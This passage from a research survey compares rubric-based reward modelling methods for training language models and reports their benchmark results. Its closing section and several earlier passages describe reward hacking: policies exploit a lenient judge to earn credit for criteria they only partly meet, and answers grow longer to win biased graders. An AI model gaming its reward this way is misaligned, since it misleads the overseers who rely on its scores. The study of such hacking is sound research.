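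A judge then compares the same answers using the new rubric. If there are two answers, Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only if the judge picks the preferred one. For longer rankings, they keep it only if the judge gets at least half of the pairs right, and they discard the pairs it gets wrong.

This filter is weak when it uses only a single pair. A judge that ignored the rubric and guessed would pass half of all rubrics, and one that could already recognise the better answer without the rubric would pass a useless rubric every time.

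The researchers then fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one to write the surviving rubrics from the prompt alone and the other to judge responses with them. Together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM. As in *CARMO*'s distillation, small models imitate larger ones, but here the researchers have used the labels to filter the examples.

Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on ten test sets. The best existing judge of similar size averaged 61.7%, and Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% when it wrote rubrics and judged without fine-tuning. About half of the 12-point gain over the untrained model comes from two parts of RewardBench 2, Precise IF and Focus. The comparison also combines the effects of showing the generator the answers, filtering the rubrics and fine-tuning both models, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

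The instructions for writing principles forbid any mention of a specific fact, name or topic. A principle for the Napoleon prompt could therefore ask for sound reasoning but not mention the Napoleonic Code. This makes the principles easier to learn and reuse, but it removes the detail that prompt-specific criteria are supposed to add. Most of what is specific to a prompt has to come from the hard rules, but the student's request contains few explicit requirements.

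### Training the generator and the judge in turn

Rubric-RM learns to imitate rubrics that worked for another judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which instead rewards the generator when its rubrics work for the judge that will use them. Rubric-ARM starts with the same kind of fine-tuning as Rubric-RM, then trains both the generator and the judge with GRPO.

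The judge trains first, using fixed rubrics that the generator has written, one for each preference pair. The judge earns a point for choosing the preferred answer and a further reward for following the required format, which includes checking every criterion. Then the generator trains while the judge stays fixed. The generator writes six rubrics for each prompt, and each rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 if it doesn't. Xu and colleagues run this cycle three times, using a new part of the data each time.

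If four of the six rubrics lead to the right choice, the mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The four successful rubrics then get an advantage of about +0.7, and the other two get about −1.4. If all six succeed, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that pair.

Training alternates between the two models because each one's reward depends on the other. If both changed at once, a rubric that worked earlier could fail because the judge had changed, and the generator would learn to avoid that rubric for no good reason.

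Xu and colleagues support their schedule with a calculation of how noisy the updates are. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge makes the right choice with a given rubric, and let $u_r$ be the gradient that makes the rubric more likely. The variance of the generator's update is

$$E\left[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}(p\,u_r)$$

The first term comes from randomness in the judge's verdict and the second from differences between rubrics. When the judge trains on a fixed rubric, only a term like the first remains. The generator's updates are provably noisier than the judge's, as long as the generator's gradients aren't too small compared with the judge's. This result is a reason to make the judge reliable before training the generator, but it doesn't compare training the two models in turns with training both at once.

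The experiments don't include that comparison either, but they do test the order. When the generator went first, average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the drop came from Precise IF, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%, while four of the ten test sets improved slightly. Removing the format reward lowered the average to 72.6%, again mostly because of Precise IF. The order and the format reward therefore seem to matter for prompts with exact instructions, but there is little evidence that they matter elsewhere.

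The full Rubric-ARM system scored 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, which uses the same base model and rubrics from the same project. On a benchmark of creative and other writing that neither system was trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and Rubric-RM 60.3%. Reversing the order of the answers changed Rubric-ARM's accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22 for the worst judge tested.

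### Writing criteria while judging

In DeepSeek-GRM, a single model reads the prompt and the answers, writes its own principles for judging them, writes a critique of the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Because the model sees the answers before it writes the principles, it may write ones that favour an answer it would already score highly. The single-call version of *CARMO* carries the same risk.

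Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek train Gemma 2 27B in two stages. In the first, pretrained judge models write several judgments of each set of answers, and the researchers fine-tune Gemma on correct ones. They leave out any set for which every judgment was correct, because it is too easy. In the second stage, they train the model with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. A strong KL penalty keeps its output in the right format.

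The trained DeepSeek-GRM model averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a Bradley–Terry reward model built from the same base model and compatible training data. The Bradley–Terry model did better on two of the four, including one with checkable answers, where it scored 66.7% against DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%. A version of DeepSeek-GRM that didn't write principles averaged 67.5%, so the principles added 2.4 points.

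Because the model samples its text, it can write different principles each time. Liu and colleagues use this by adding up the scores from several runs:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ on run $j$. One sampled run averaged 67.9%, eight runs 70.6% and 32 runs 71.0%. A second reward model was trained to predict which runs were correct, and using only the half of the 32 runs that it rated highest raised the average to 72.8%. GPT-4o averaged 71.3%.

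Adding up scores from several runs reduces the effect of errors that vary between runs, but it makes a bias that every run shares more likely to decide the result. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the one with a list leads by an average of 0.5 points per run, with a standard deviation of 2. If the runs are independent and the leads are normally distributed, the answer with the list wins about 60% of the time after one run and 92% of the time after 32.

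### How a bias in the labels becomes a criterion

Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and DeepSeek-GRM are all trained to treat criteria as good when they reproduce the labels. If the labels favour answers simply for being long or formatted, criteria with the same bias will look better than they are.

If labellers compared 100 pairs of equally good answers, and only one answer in each pair had a list, they might choose the one with the list 60 times. A judge using a criterion about the quality of the analysis would have to guess, and would agree with about 50 of the labels. A judge using a criterion that asks for "a clear structure" would agree with 60 if it took this to mean a list. The *OpenRubrics* filter would keep the structure criterion more often, and Rubric-ARM's training would make it more common.

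A model that generates criteria from the prompt can at least learn when lists are appropriate. Its criteria could favour lists of steps in instructions and continuous prose in essays, whereas a reward model with one weight for lists would treat them the same way in both.

Writing a preference down should also make it easier to find and remove. A developer who sees "uses bullet points" in a rubric for an essay can delete it. But Rubric-ARM trains the judge as well as the rubric generator. If the judge learns from the labels that "a clear structure" means a list, a developer reading the rubric won't see the preference for lists.

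The data behind *OpenRubrics* is likely to introduce some bias. It includes preference data from Skywork, where answers with lists won more often than answers without them. For science and medicine, two existing reward models ranked the answers, so the generator may have had to explain a ranking that partly reflected length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may still contain biases from the underlying models and data. The DeepSeek paper gives a similar warning about automatically generated principles.

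A model that is told which answer won may also justify the result without properly evaluating the answers. In DeepSeek-GRM's first training stage, the researchers sometimes told the models writing the judgments which answer was best. Those models then sometimes took shortcuts in their critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The generator in *OpenRubrics* is always given the ranking.

A judge can choose the right answer for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques written by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. In mathematics, correct answers rarely came with invalid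 reasoning, because a correct solution is hard to guess.

In one example, the judge picks the right one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution because it is comprehensive and lists several factors. In the human critique, the same answer is better because the other one contains historical errors. A reward based only on the label would reinforce both reasons equally.

These percentages are approximate because a language model decided whether each critique matched the human one, and a valid point that the person hadn't made could count as flawed. The study concerns critiques rather than rubrics, but its remedy could apply to both. Wang and colleagues also rewarded critiques that matched the main points of the human ones, and two small judges became more accurate than when rewarded only for correct choices.

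### Evidence on length and formatting

The few complete rubrics published for Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM don't simply reward length. Of five examples, four reward conciseness or discourage unnecessary elaboration, and three reward a clear or logical structure. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

One example shows how a rubric can counter a preference for longer answers. The prompt asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs, and two other judges prefer a longer answer that breaks the limit. Rubric-RM makes the limit a hard rule and picks the shorter answer. This works because the user stated a limit, unlike the student who asked about Napoleon.

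RM-Bench is a more systematic test because some of its wrong answers are longer and better formatted than the right ones. On its chat questions, Rubric-RM scored 65.7%, compared with 63.9% for the same base model prompted to write and use rubrics. Rubric-ARM scored 69.2%, compared with 64.2% for the prompted model in the Rubric-ARM study. For both systems, training on the labels helped much less here than on the other nine test sets.

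The evidence from policies trained on these systems' choices is mixed. Both papers used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the model's own answers, ranked by the reward model, and measured win rates with and without corrections for style. AlpacaEval corrects for length, while Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, also corrects for formatting. Skywork is an ordinary trained scorer.

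| Source of preferences | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 33.5% | 36.2% | 51.3% | 42.8% |
| Skywork | 44.8% | 41.5% | 55.1% | 50.3% |
| Rubric-RM | 47.0% | 41.3% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 47.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% |

On AlpacaEval, correcting for length shrinks Rubric-ARM's gain from 13.6 points to 6.3 and Rubric-RM's from 13.5 to 5.1. The correction raised the original model's win rate but lowered every trained policy's, which suggests that training made the answers longer. The gain from Skywork, which doesn't use rubrics, shrinks from 11.3 to 5.3, so on this measure the rubrics did not clearly protect against length bias.

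Arena-Hard gives the opposite result. Correcting for style lowers the Skywork policy's score by almost five points but raises the Rubric-ARM policy's by 1.7. Formatting seems to contribute less to the scores of the policies trained with rubrics there. The Skywork results come from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the contrast.

### Using criteria to edit the training data

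*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria to create training pairs that teach a reward model what should and shouldn't change its score. The finished reward model scores answers without using any criteria, which saves the work of generating and applying them, but developers can't inspect the criteria behind a particular score.

The method, called Crome, first has a language model list the attributes that matter for an answer, such as factuality or relevance. The model then rewrites the answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. In an essay about Napoleon, for example, the model might remove only the explanation of how the Napoleonic Code influenced other countries. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair, with the better version labelled as preferred.

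Rewriting an answer can also change its length. The essay is shorter without the explanation, so the pair could also teach the reward model that longer answers are better. To counter this, Crome attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question, such as how to repair a bicycle, and labels them a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so the longer one should get no extra credit. Crome does the same with the original preference pairs. Unlike *ODIN*, it doesn't need anyone to identify length or lists as the problem.

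For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Srivastava and colleagues keep generated pairs only if an ordinary reward model is unsure about them or gets them wrong, then train on these together with the original data.

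Even with the tied pairs, a reward model could learn to ignore lists only when an answer doesn't fit the question, and still favour them when it does. The original preference labels remain in the training data and may reinforce that preference for lists.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. They trained two kinds of reward model, one that compares answers directly and one that gives each answer a Bradley–Terry score. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

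| Type of reward model | Measure | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct comparison | Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Direct comparison | Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from the Safety and Reasoning categories. On Chat Hard, the category with the most misleading answers, Crome beat RRM in three of six comparisons across different base models and lost in the other three. Crome's higher average therefore isn't good evidence that it resists misleading answers better than RRM does.

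reWordBench tests robustness more directly by altering RewardBench items in ways that should preserve the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The benchmark wasn't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with advice from its creators. Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. However, its accuracy still fell by 19.8% between RewardBench and reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its lead on the altered items is therefore a lead it already had on the originals.

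Another kind of tied pair closes the loophole. The question stays the same, and a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. The reward model then has to ignore style in answers that do fit the question. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Training without tied pairs did worse than either. However, the rewritten answer may still have weaker content, in which case the tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

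Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome with best-of-n selection. Crome and the ordinary reward model each chose from the same number of answers, and GPT-4 compared their choices. With four answers each, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The margin grew because there were fewer ties, but Crome won 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases. Its advantage therefore held under stronger selection but didn't increase. GPT-4's bias towards formatting may have affected the results.

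## Gains from training language models on prompt-specific criteria

Researchers test whether a reward improves a policy by training copies of one model on the same prompts with different rewards, then comparing the resulting policies on benchmarks not used in training. Unlike in an accuracy test, the policy can find and exploit the reward's mistakes.

The results are easy to misread because adding prompt-specific criteria usually changes several things at once, and few experiments test them separately. Suppose one policy is trained on a judge's overall rating and another on a rubric written from a reference answer. If the second does better, it could be because its judge had criteria at all, because the criteria were specific to the prompt, or because they contained the correct answer.

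### Medical and scientific questions

Gunjal and colleagues used their medical and scientific rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge. For comparison, they trained a policy on GPT-4o-mini's rating of each answer from 1 to 10, without a rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues report that implicit aggregation improved on direct rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so 7% would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. The policy trained with explicit aggregation also beat the starting model.

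The HealthBench experiment that compared rubrics written with and without reference answers (35.9% and 32.0%) also included policies trained without rubrics. One trained on a judge's direct ratings scored 23.9%, and one trained on ratings the judge made by comparing answers with a reference answer scored 31.7%. Rubrics therefore added about eight points without reference answers and about four with them. Fine-tuning the model to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%.

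The rubrics didn't need to come from a strong model. Without reference answers, GPT-4o-mini wrote rubrics that led to a score of 32.7%, even though it was also the judge. Rubrics by a model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. A judge can apparently give a better training signal by following criteria it could have written itself.

A less flattering explanation is that the policy learned to cover more points, which gives an answer more chances to score because HealthBench also uses rubrics. Training on almost any rubric would teach this, which would explain why the choice of generator mattered so little. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench grader, so the test missed the same kinds of errors as the training reward.

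Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version that applied the same equally weighted list of criteria to every prompt, with items such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, and they conclude that effective training requires criteria written for each prompt. But the prompt-specific rubrics came from reference answers, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of specific criteria from the benefit of having access to the answer.

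### Checklists for everyday requests

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested prompt-specific criteria on ordinary requests to chatbots. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was given answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each item.

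The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, such as whether the answer contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average was preferred. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

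In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the prompt-specific criteria allowed policies to sometimes write a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, they added one fixed criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

They compared the resulting policy with policies trained on preferences from four other sources. Two sources used the same 72-billion-parameter judge, one to give an overall score and the other to grade each of UltraFeedback's four fixed criteria separately. The other two were the trained reward models Skywork and ArmoRM.

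| Source of preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 75.0% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| Judge, no criteria | 73.0% | 81.5% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 33.4% |
| Judge, four fixed criteria | 71.5% | 80.8% | 80.0% | 47.9% | 38.7% |
| Skywork | 75.8% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
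| ArmoRM | 73.8% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| Judge, checklists | 77.3% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 48.4% | 37.1% |

The checklist policy did best on the first three benchmarks, which measure how well a model follows explicit requirements. The Skywork policy did better on the last two, which use more general requests. On every benchmark, checklists beat the same judge used without criteria, which is good evidence that written criteria help.

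The evidence that prompt-specific criteria work better than fixed ones is weaker. The checklist policy scored about four to six points higher on the instruction-following benchmarks, but only half a point higher on Arena-Hard and 1.6 points lower on AlpacaEval. Without the length correction, it scored 2.5 points higher on AlpacaEval, so its advantage there probably came from longer answers. The methods also differed in other ways, as the one with fixed criteria used a five-point scale and did not use programs to help with scoring.

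A checklist extracted from an instruction largely restates the requirements in it, so it makes sense that the gains are largest on benchmarks that count met requirements. Programs check IFEval answers, so the gain there can't come from exploiting a judge. But that gain depends on lenient marking, which tidies up answers before checking them. Under strict marking, the checklist policy scored 72.6%, compared with 72.5% before training.

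Checklists written from the prompt alone, as in *CARMO*, did less well. Training on them raised the InFoBench score to 84.3%, but left the FollowBench (82.5%) and IFEval (74.3%) scores no better than before. Much of the useful detail seems to have come from seeing how actual answers fail.

The study also shows that a judge's accuracy can be a poor predictor of its value in training. On RewardBench, the checklist judge was less accurate than Skywork in Safety (71.4% against 93.0%), Reasoning (88.5% against 98.1%) and Chat Hard (80.7% against 89.9%). The policy trained with the checklist judge still followed instructions better than the one trained with Skywork, but the Skywork policy won on general requests. In the accuracy test, the generator also had to write checklists without seeing other models' answers, so the judge had weaker checklists than in training.

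### *CARMO*'s training results

Gupta and colleagues tested *CARMO* in training by relabelling UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo, using generated criteria, decided which answers were better. They then trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on either the original labels or the new ones. They used DPO and SWEPO, a related method that learns from several scored answers to a prompt at once instead of a single pair. The AlpacaEval win rates were as follows:

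| Model and method | Length-controlled, original labels | Length-controlled, *CARMO* labels | Raw, original labels | Raw, *CARMO* labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 16.59% | 17.99% | 13.76% | 16.28% |
| Mistral 7B, SWEPO | 20.32% | 22.56% | 14.94% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 16.87% | 19.31% | 14.06% | 17.47% |
| Llama 3 8B, SWEPO | 18.89% | 22.15% | 15.26% | 19.45% |

The *CARMO* labels led to higher scores in all four cases, and on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench as well. Some of the gains are small. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 17%, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the DPO gain of 1.4 points on Mistral is weak evidence by itself. The consistency of the gains across models and methods is more convincing.

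The raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled one every time, most likely because training on *CARMO* labels made the policies write longer answers. For Mistral with SWEPO, the raw gain was 6.2 points and the length-controlled gain 2.2. The table doesn't give answer lengths, but the length correction, which favours policies with shorter answers, added 5.4 points to the SWEPO policy trained on the original labels and only 1.5 to the one trained on *CARMO* labels. Longer answers can be better, and some gain remains after the correction, but a method meant to stop policies from exploiting length should not get so much of its raw improvement from length.

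The change of labelling model is a serious confound. GPT-4 produced the original labels, and GPT-4 Turbo produced the new ones. The newer labeller may have improved the policies even without the generated criteria. GPT-4 Turbo is also AlpacaEval's judge, so the *CARMO* policies were trained on preferences from the same model family that later graded them. Relabelling the data with GPT-4 Turbo and the four original criteria would have shown how much the new criteria contributed.

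### Changing only the criteria

A cleaner experiment keeps the prompts, judge and training procedure fixed and replaces one set of criteria with another. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, did this with a model that reviews scientific papers. Given a paper and a type of weakness, it writes claims about what is wrong and suggestions for fixing it. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples, then continued with GRPO using one of three rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the results:

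| Training | Claims, technical accuracy | Claims, overall | Suggestions, actionability | Suggestions, overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, one fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, specific rubrics | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The specific rubrics beat the fixed one by 8.5 to 13.5 points, the largest such difference in any of these studies. But the fixed rubric was a weak baseline. Training on it lowered three of the four scores, and the specific rubrics beat a judge with no rubric by only 2.7 to 5.2 points. More than half of the gap between specific and fixed criteria therefore comes from the harm done by this particular fixed rubric.

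The specific rubrics also contained more information, because GPT-5.4 wrote each one using a human-written reference, a reference of its own and several of the fine-tuned model's attempts. It could therefore name the experiment a reviewer should request and penalise mistakes the model was already making. The ablation shows that such rubrics work well, but some of the benefit may come from the references. The results also depend on GPT-5.4, which wrote the rubrics, supplied the rewards and graded the test, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

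The comparison in *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) depends less on judges, because three of its four benchmarks consist of mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward from five generic criteria, including computational accuracy, logical coherence and coverage of key steps. They then replaced these with criteria specific to each question, keeping the data, judge and training budget the same.

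Their question-specific criteria start from a framework written by experts. Doctoral students wrote 103 reusable criteria for mathematics, and physicians wrote 50 for medicine. For each question, language models choose the relevant ones, turn them into specific requirements, and then check and rewrite the result. Wang and colleagues also trained on rubrics from before this last step, and on ordinary rubrics that other researchers had generated separately for each question:

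| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | HealthBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 84.26% | 23.33% | 55.89% | 45.43% |
| Final answer correct or not | 89.16% | 37.75% | 58.65% | – |
| Five generic criteria | 87.62% | 39.31% | 57.75% | 47.84% |
| Ordinary rubric for each question | 89.74% | 32.98% | 57.64% | 47.27% |
| Expert-based rubric, before refinement | 86.92% | 36.67% | 56.10% | 48.18% |
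| Expert-based rubric, refined | 90.92% | 41.63% | 58.97% | 50.54% |

The refined rubrics beat the generic criteria on all four benchmarks by 1.2 to 3.3 points, which is a real but modest advantage if it replicates. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 2.3-point gain amounts to less than one problem. The five generic criteria that Wang and colleagues list are all about mathematics. If they used the same five for medicine, the refined rubrics had only a weak baseline to beat on HealthBench.

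The other rows are more informative about specificity. Ordinary rubrics for each question scored lower than the five generic criteria on three of the four benchmarks, with a gap of more than six points on AIME. The expert-based rubrics also scored lower than the generic criteria on all three mathematics benchmarks until the models had refined them. Question-specific criteria therefore had to be good ones to improve on a sensible fixed list.

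A poor fixed list of criteria can make prompt-specific criteria look more valuable than they are. *RARE* (2026) compares two runs that trained a model to write video scripts, one with the original shared rubric and one with a revised version. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same data in the same order. The run with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. Both rubrics applied to every prompt of the same type, so the gain came entirely from improving the shared criteria.

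*AMARIS* (2026) finds that improving criteria helps even when they are already specific to the prompt. Updating the criteria during training raised scores by 2.0 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.9 on HealthBench, compared with keeping the first version. A separate run that used the final version from the start achieved most of the same improvement. The gains from updating are about as large as *APTER*'s gain from replacing generic criteria with specific ones.

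Fixed criteria can also stop being useful because the policy soon meets nearly all of them. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the reward from static rubrics reached the mid-90s out of 100 within about 25 training steps, which left the policy little to learn from. A prompt-specific rubric that never changes can have the same problem.

Specific criteria can improve some qualities at the expense of others. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares a policy trained on both generic and specific criteria with one trained only on the generic ones. Judges working from guidelines written for human annotators preferred the research plans of the policy trained on both in 63.4% of comparisons. Its plans won 88.0% of comparisons on whether they addressed the requirements and 85.3% on soundness, but only 16.2% on feasibility. Trying to satisfy every listed requirement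 may make a plan too ambitious to carry out.

The gains may not carry over to other kinds of prompts. Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 general prompts from *OpenRubrics* and tested it on HealthBench. The model scored 38.14 before training, 38.08 after training on rubrics generated directly from the prompts, and 38.93 with their more elaborate method. The differences were even smaller with the model's extended reasoning turned off. The training set was small and not specifically medical, so these results are compatible with the gains Gunjal and colleagues found after training on medical questions. But they suggest that those gains depended on training prompts that resembled the test.

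### Benchmarks that resemble the reward

Many of these benchmarks use a judge much like the one that supplied the reward. A policy that has learned to get high ratings from such judges would score well on these benchmarks even if its answers were no more useful to people.

In *APTER*'s medical results, training raised HealthBench scores far more than exam scores. The complete method, which also fine-tunes the policy on criteria it keeps failing, raised Qwen3-8B's HealthBench score by 15.4 points, but its scores on two multiple-choice medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA, rose by less than 0.1 points each. Two other Qwen models gained 16 to 18 points on HealthBench. One of them also gained 7.2 points on MedQA, but their other exam gains were all below 1.5 points.

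Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that an open-ended clinical answer has to meet several requirements, while an exam question depends mainly on the final choice. A policy could learn to include warnings and ask for missing details without learning any new medicine, and patients might well benefit. But a policy that had learned which phrases satisfy a rubric judge would get the same scores. The exam results can't show which of these happened, because the exams don't test the quality of a written answer.

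Testing with a different judge from the one used in training helps, but less than it might seem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automated scoring, cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *APTER* used different judges for medical training and testing, but both came from the Qwen family.

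Scoring with programs or answer keys avoids this problem, and some gains appear there too, as in *APTER*'s mathematics results and the GPQA-Diamond result of Gunjal and colleagues. These gains are mostly smaller than those on judged benchmarks, and they are little evidence of improvement on essays like the one the student wanted on Napoleon.

Human evaluation is rarer. Ma and colleagues had people compare their finished system with other models on 200 examples. The annotators preferred its reviews to GPT-5.1's in about 55% of comparisons for claims and 57% for suggestions, counting ties as half, and split almost evenly on technical accuracy. That supports the system as a whole, but the annotators didn't compare policies trained on fixed rubrics with policies trained on specific ones. When independent judges make that comparison without seeing any rubric, the apparent gain from specific rubrics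 turns into a loss in some experiments.

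## Hacking of the criteria, measured by independent judges

Researchers can test what a policy has learned from a rubric by training it against one judge and then having stronger judges outside the training loop grade its answers twice. The stronger judges first use the same rubric. If they give lower scores than the training judge, the training judge has credited criteria that the answers don't meet, which a better training judge could fix. They then compare the answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric. If they prefer the trained policy's answers when they use the rubric but the untrained model's when they don't, the rubric omits something that matters, and a better training judge couldn't fix that.

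Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and on 19,800 scientific ones, and each prompt had its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

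On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its mistakes usually favoured the answer. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts marked a criterion as met when the panel had marked it as unmet, and 4.4% made the opposite mistake. A policy can exploit the first kind of mistake because it raises the policy's score.

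### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. They picked out the newly credited criteria, which are those that the training judge credited at this check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of them, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{all newly credited weight}}$$

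If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The training score under the weak judge climbed steeply in both fields, but the reference score levelled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. So the policy got better at meeting the criteria, but its later gains in training score were mostly false credit. Its HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

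Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher reference scores than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend. Random judging errors often turn a "no" into a "yes" between two checks, so newly credited criteria contain an unusually large share of mistakes. This helps explain why the medical rate started at 39% when only about 10% of the weak judge's verdicts were too generous. Some of the 15–28% under the strong judge is probably also noise of this kind, and a steady rate is weak evidence that the policy was exploiting that judge. But the measure also misses some false credit, because it ignores criteria on which the panel disagrees.

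### Three kinds of judging error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake in one sentence and a smaller model sort the explanations into three kinds. The examples below from the Napoleon prompt are invented.

In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, the judge might credit an essay that covers only Italy when the criterion asks how the Napoleonic Code shaped civil law in both Italy and the Netherlands. The judge made this error even though the grading instructions allow credit only when the answer meets every part of the criterion.

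In 34.6% of these cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated. For example, a criterion might require an essay to say that the Code abolished feudal privileges. The essay says only that the Code modernised the law, but the judge marks the criterion as met. This group also includes cases where a criterion requires a recommendation and the reason for it, and the judge gives credit for the recommendation alone.

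In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted something related to what the criterion asked for, but not the same. For example, if a criterion asked how the end of the Holy Roman Empire prepared the way for German unification, the judge would credit an essay with only a general paragraph on German nationalism.

All three errors let a policy earn points by touching on a subject without dealing with it properly. The weak judge made about seven times as many of them as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same mistakes less often. The sorting relies on language models, though, and GPT-5.4's instructions were written as if the panel were always right.

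Some criteria are hard for almost any judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of disputed rubric items. On the harder half, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

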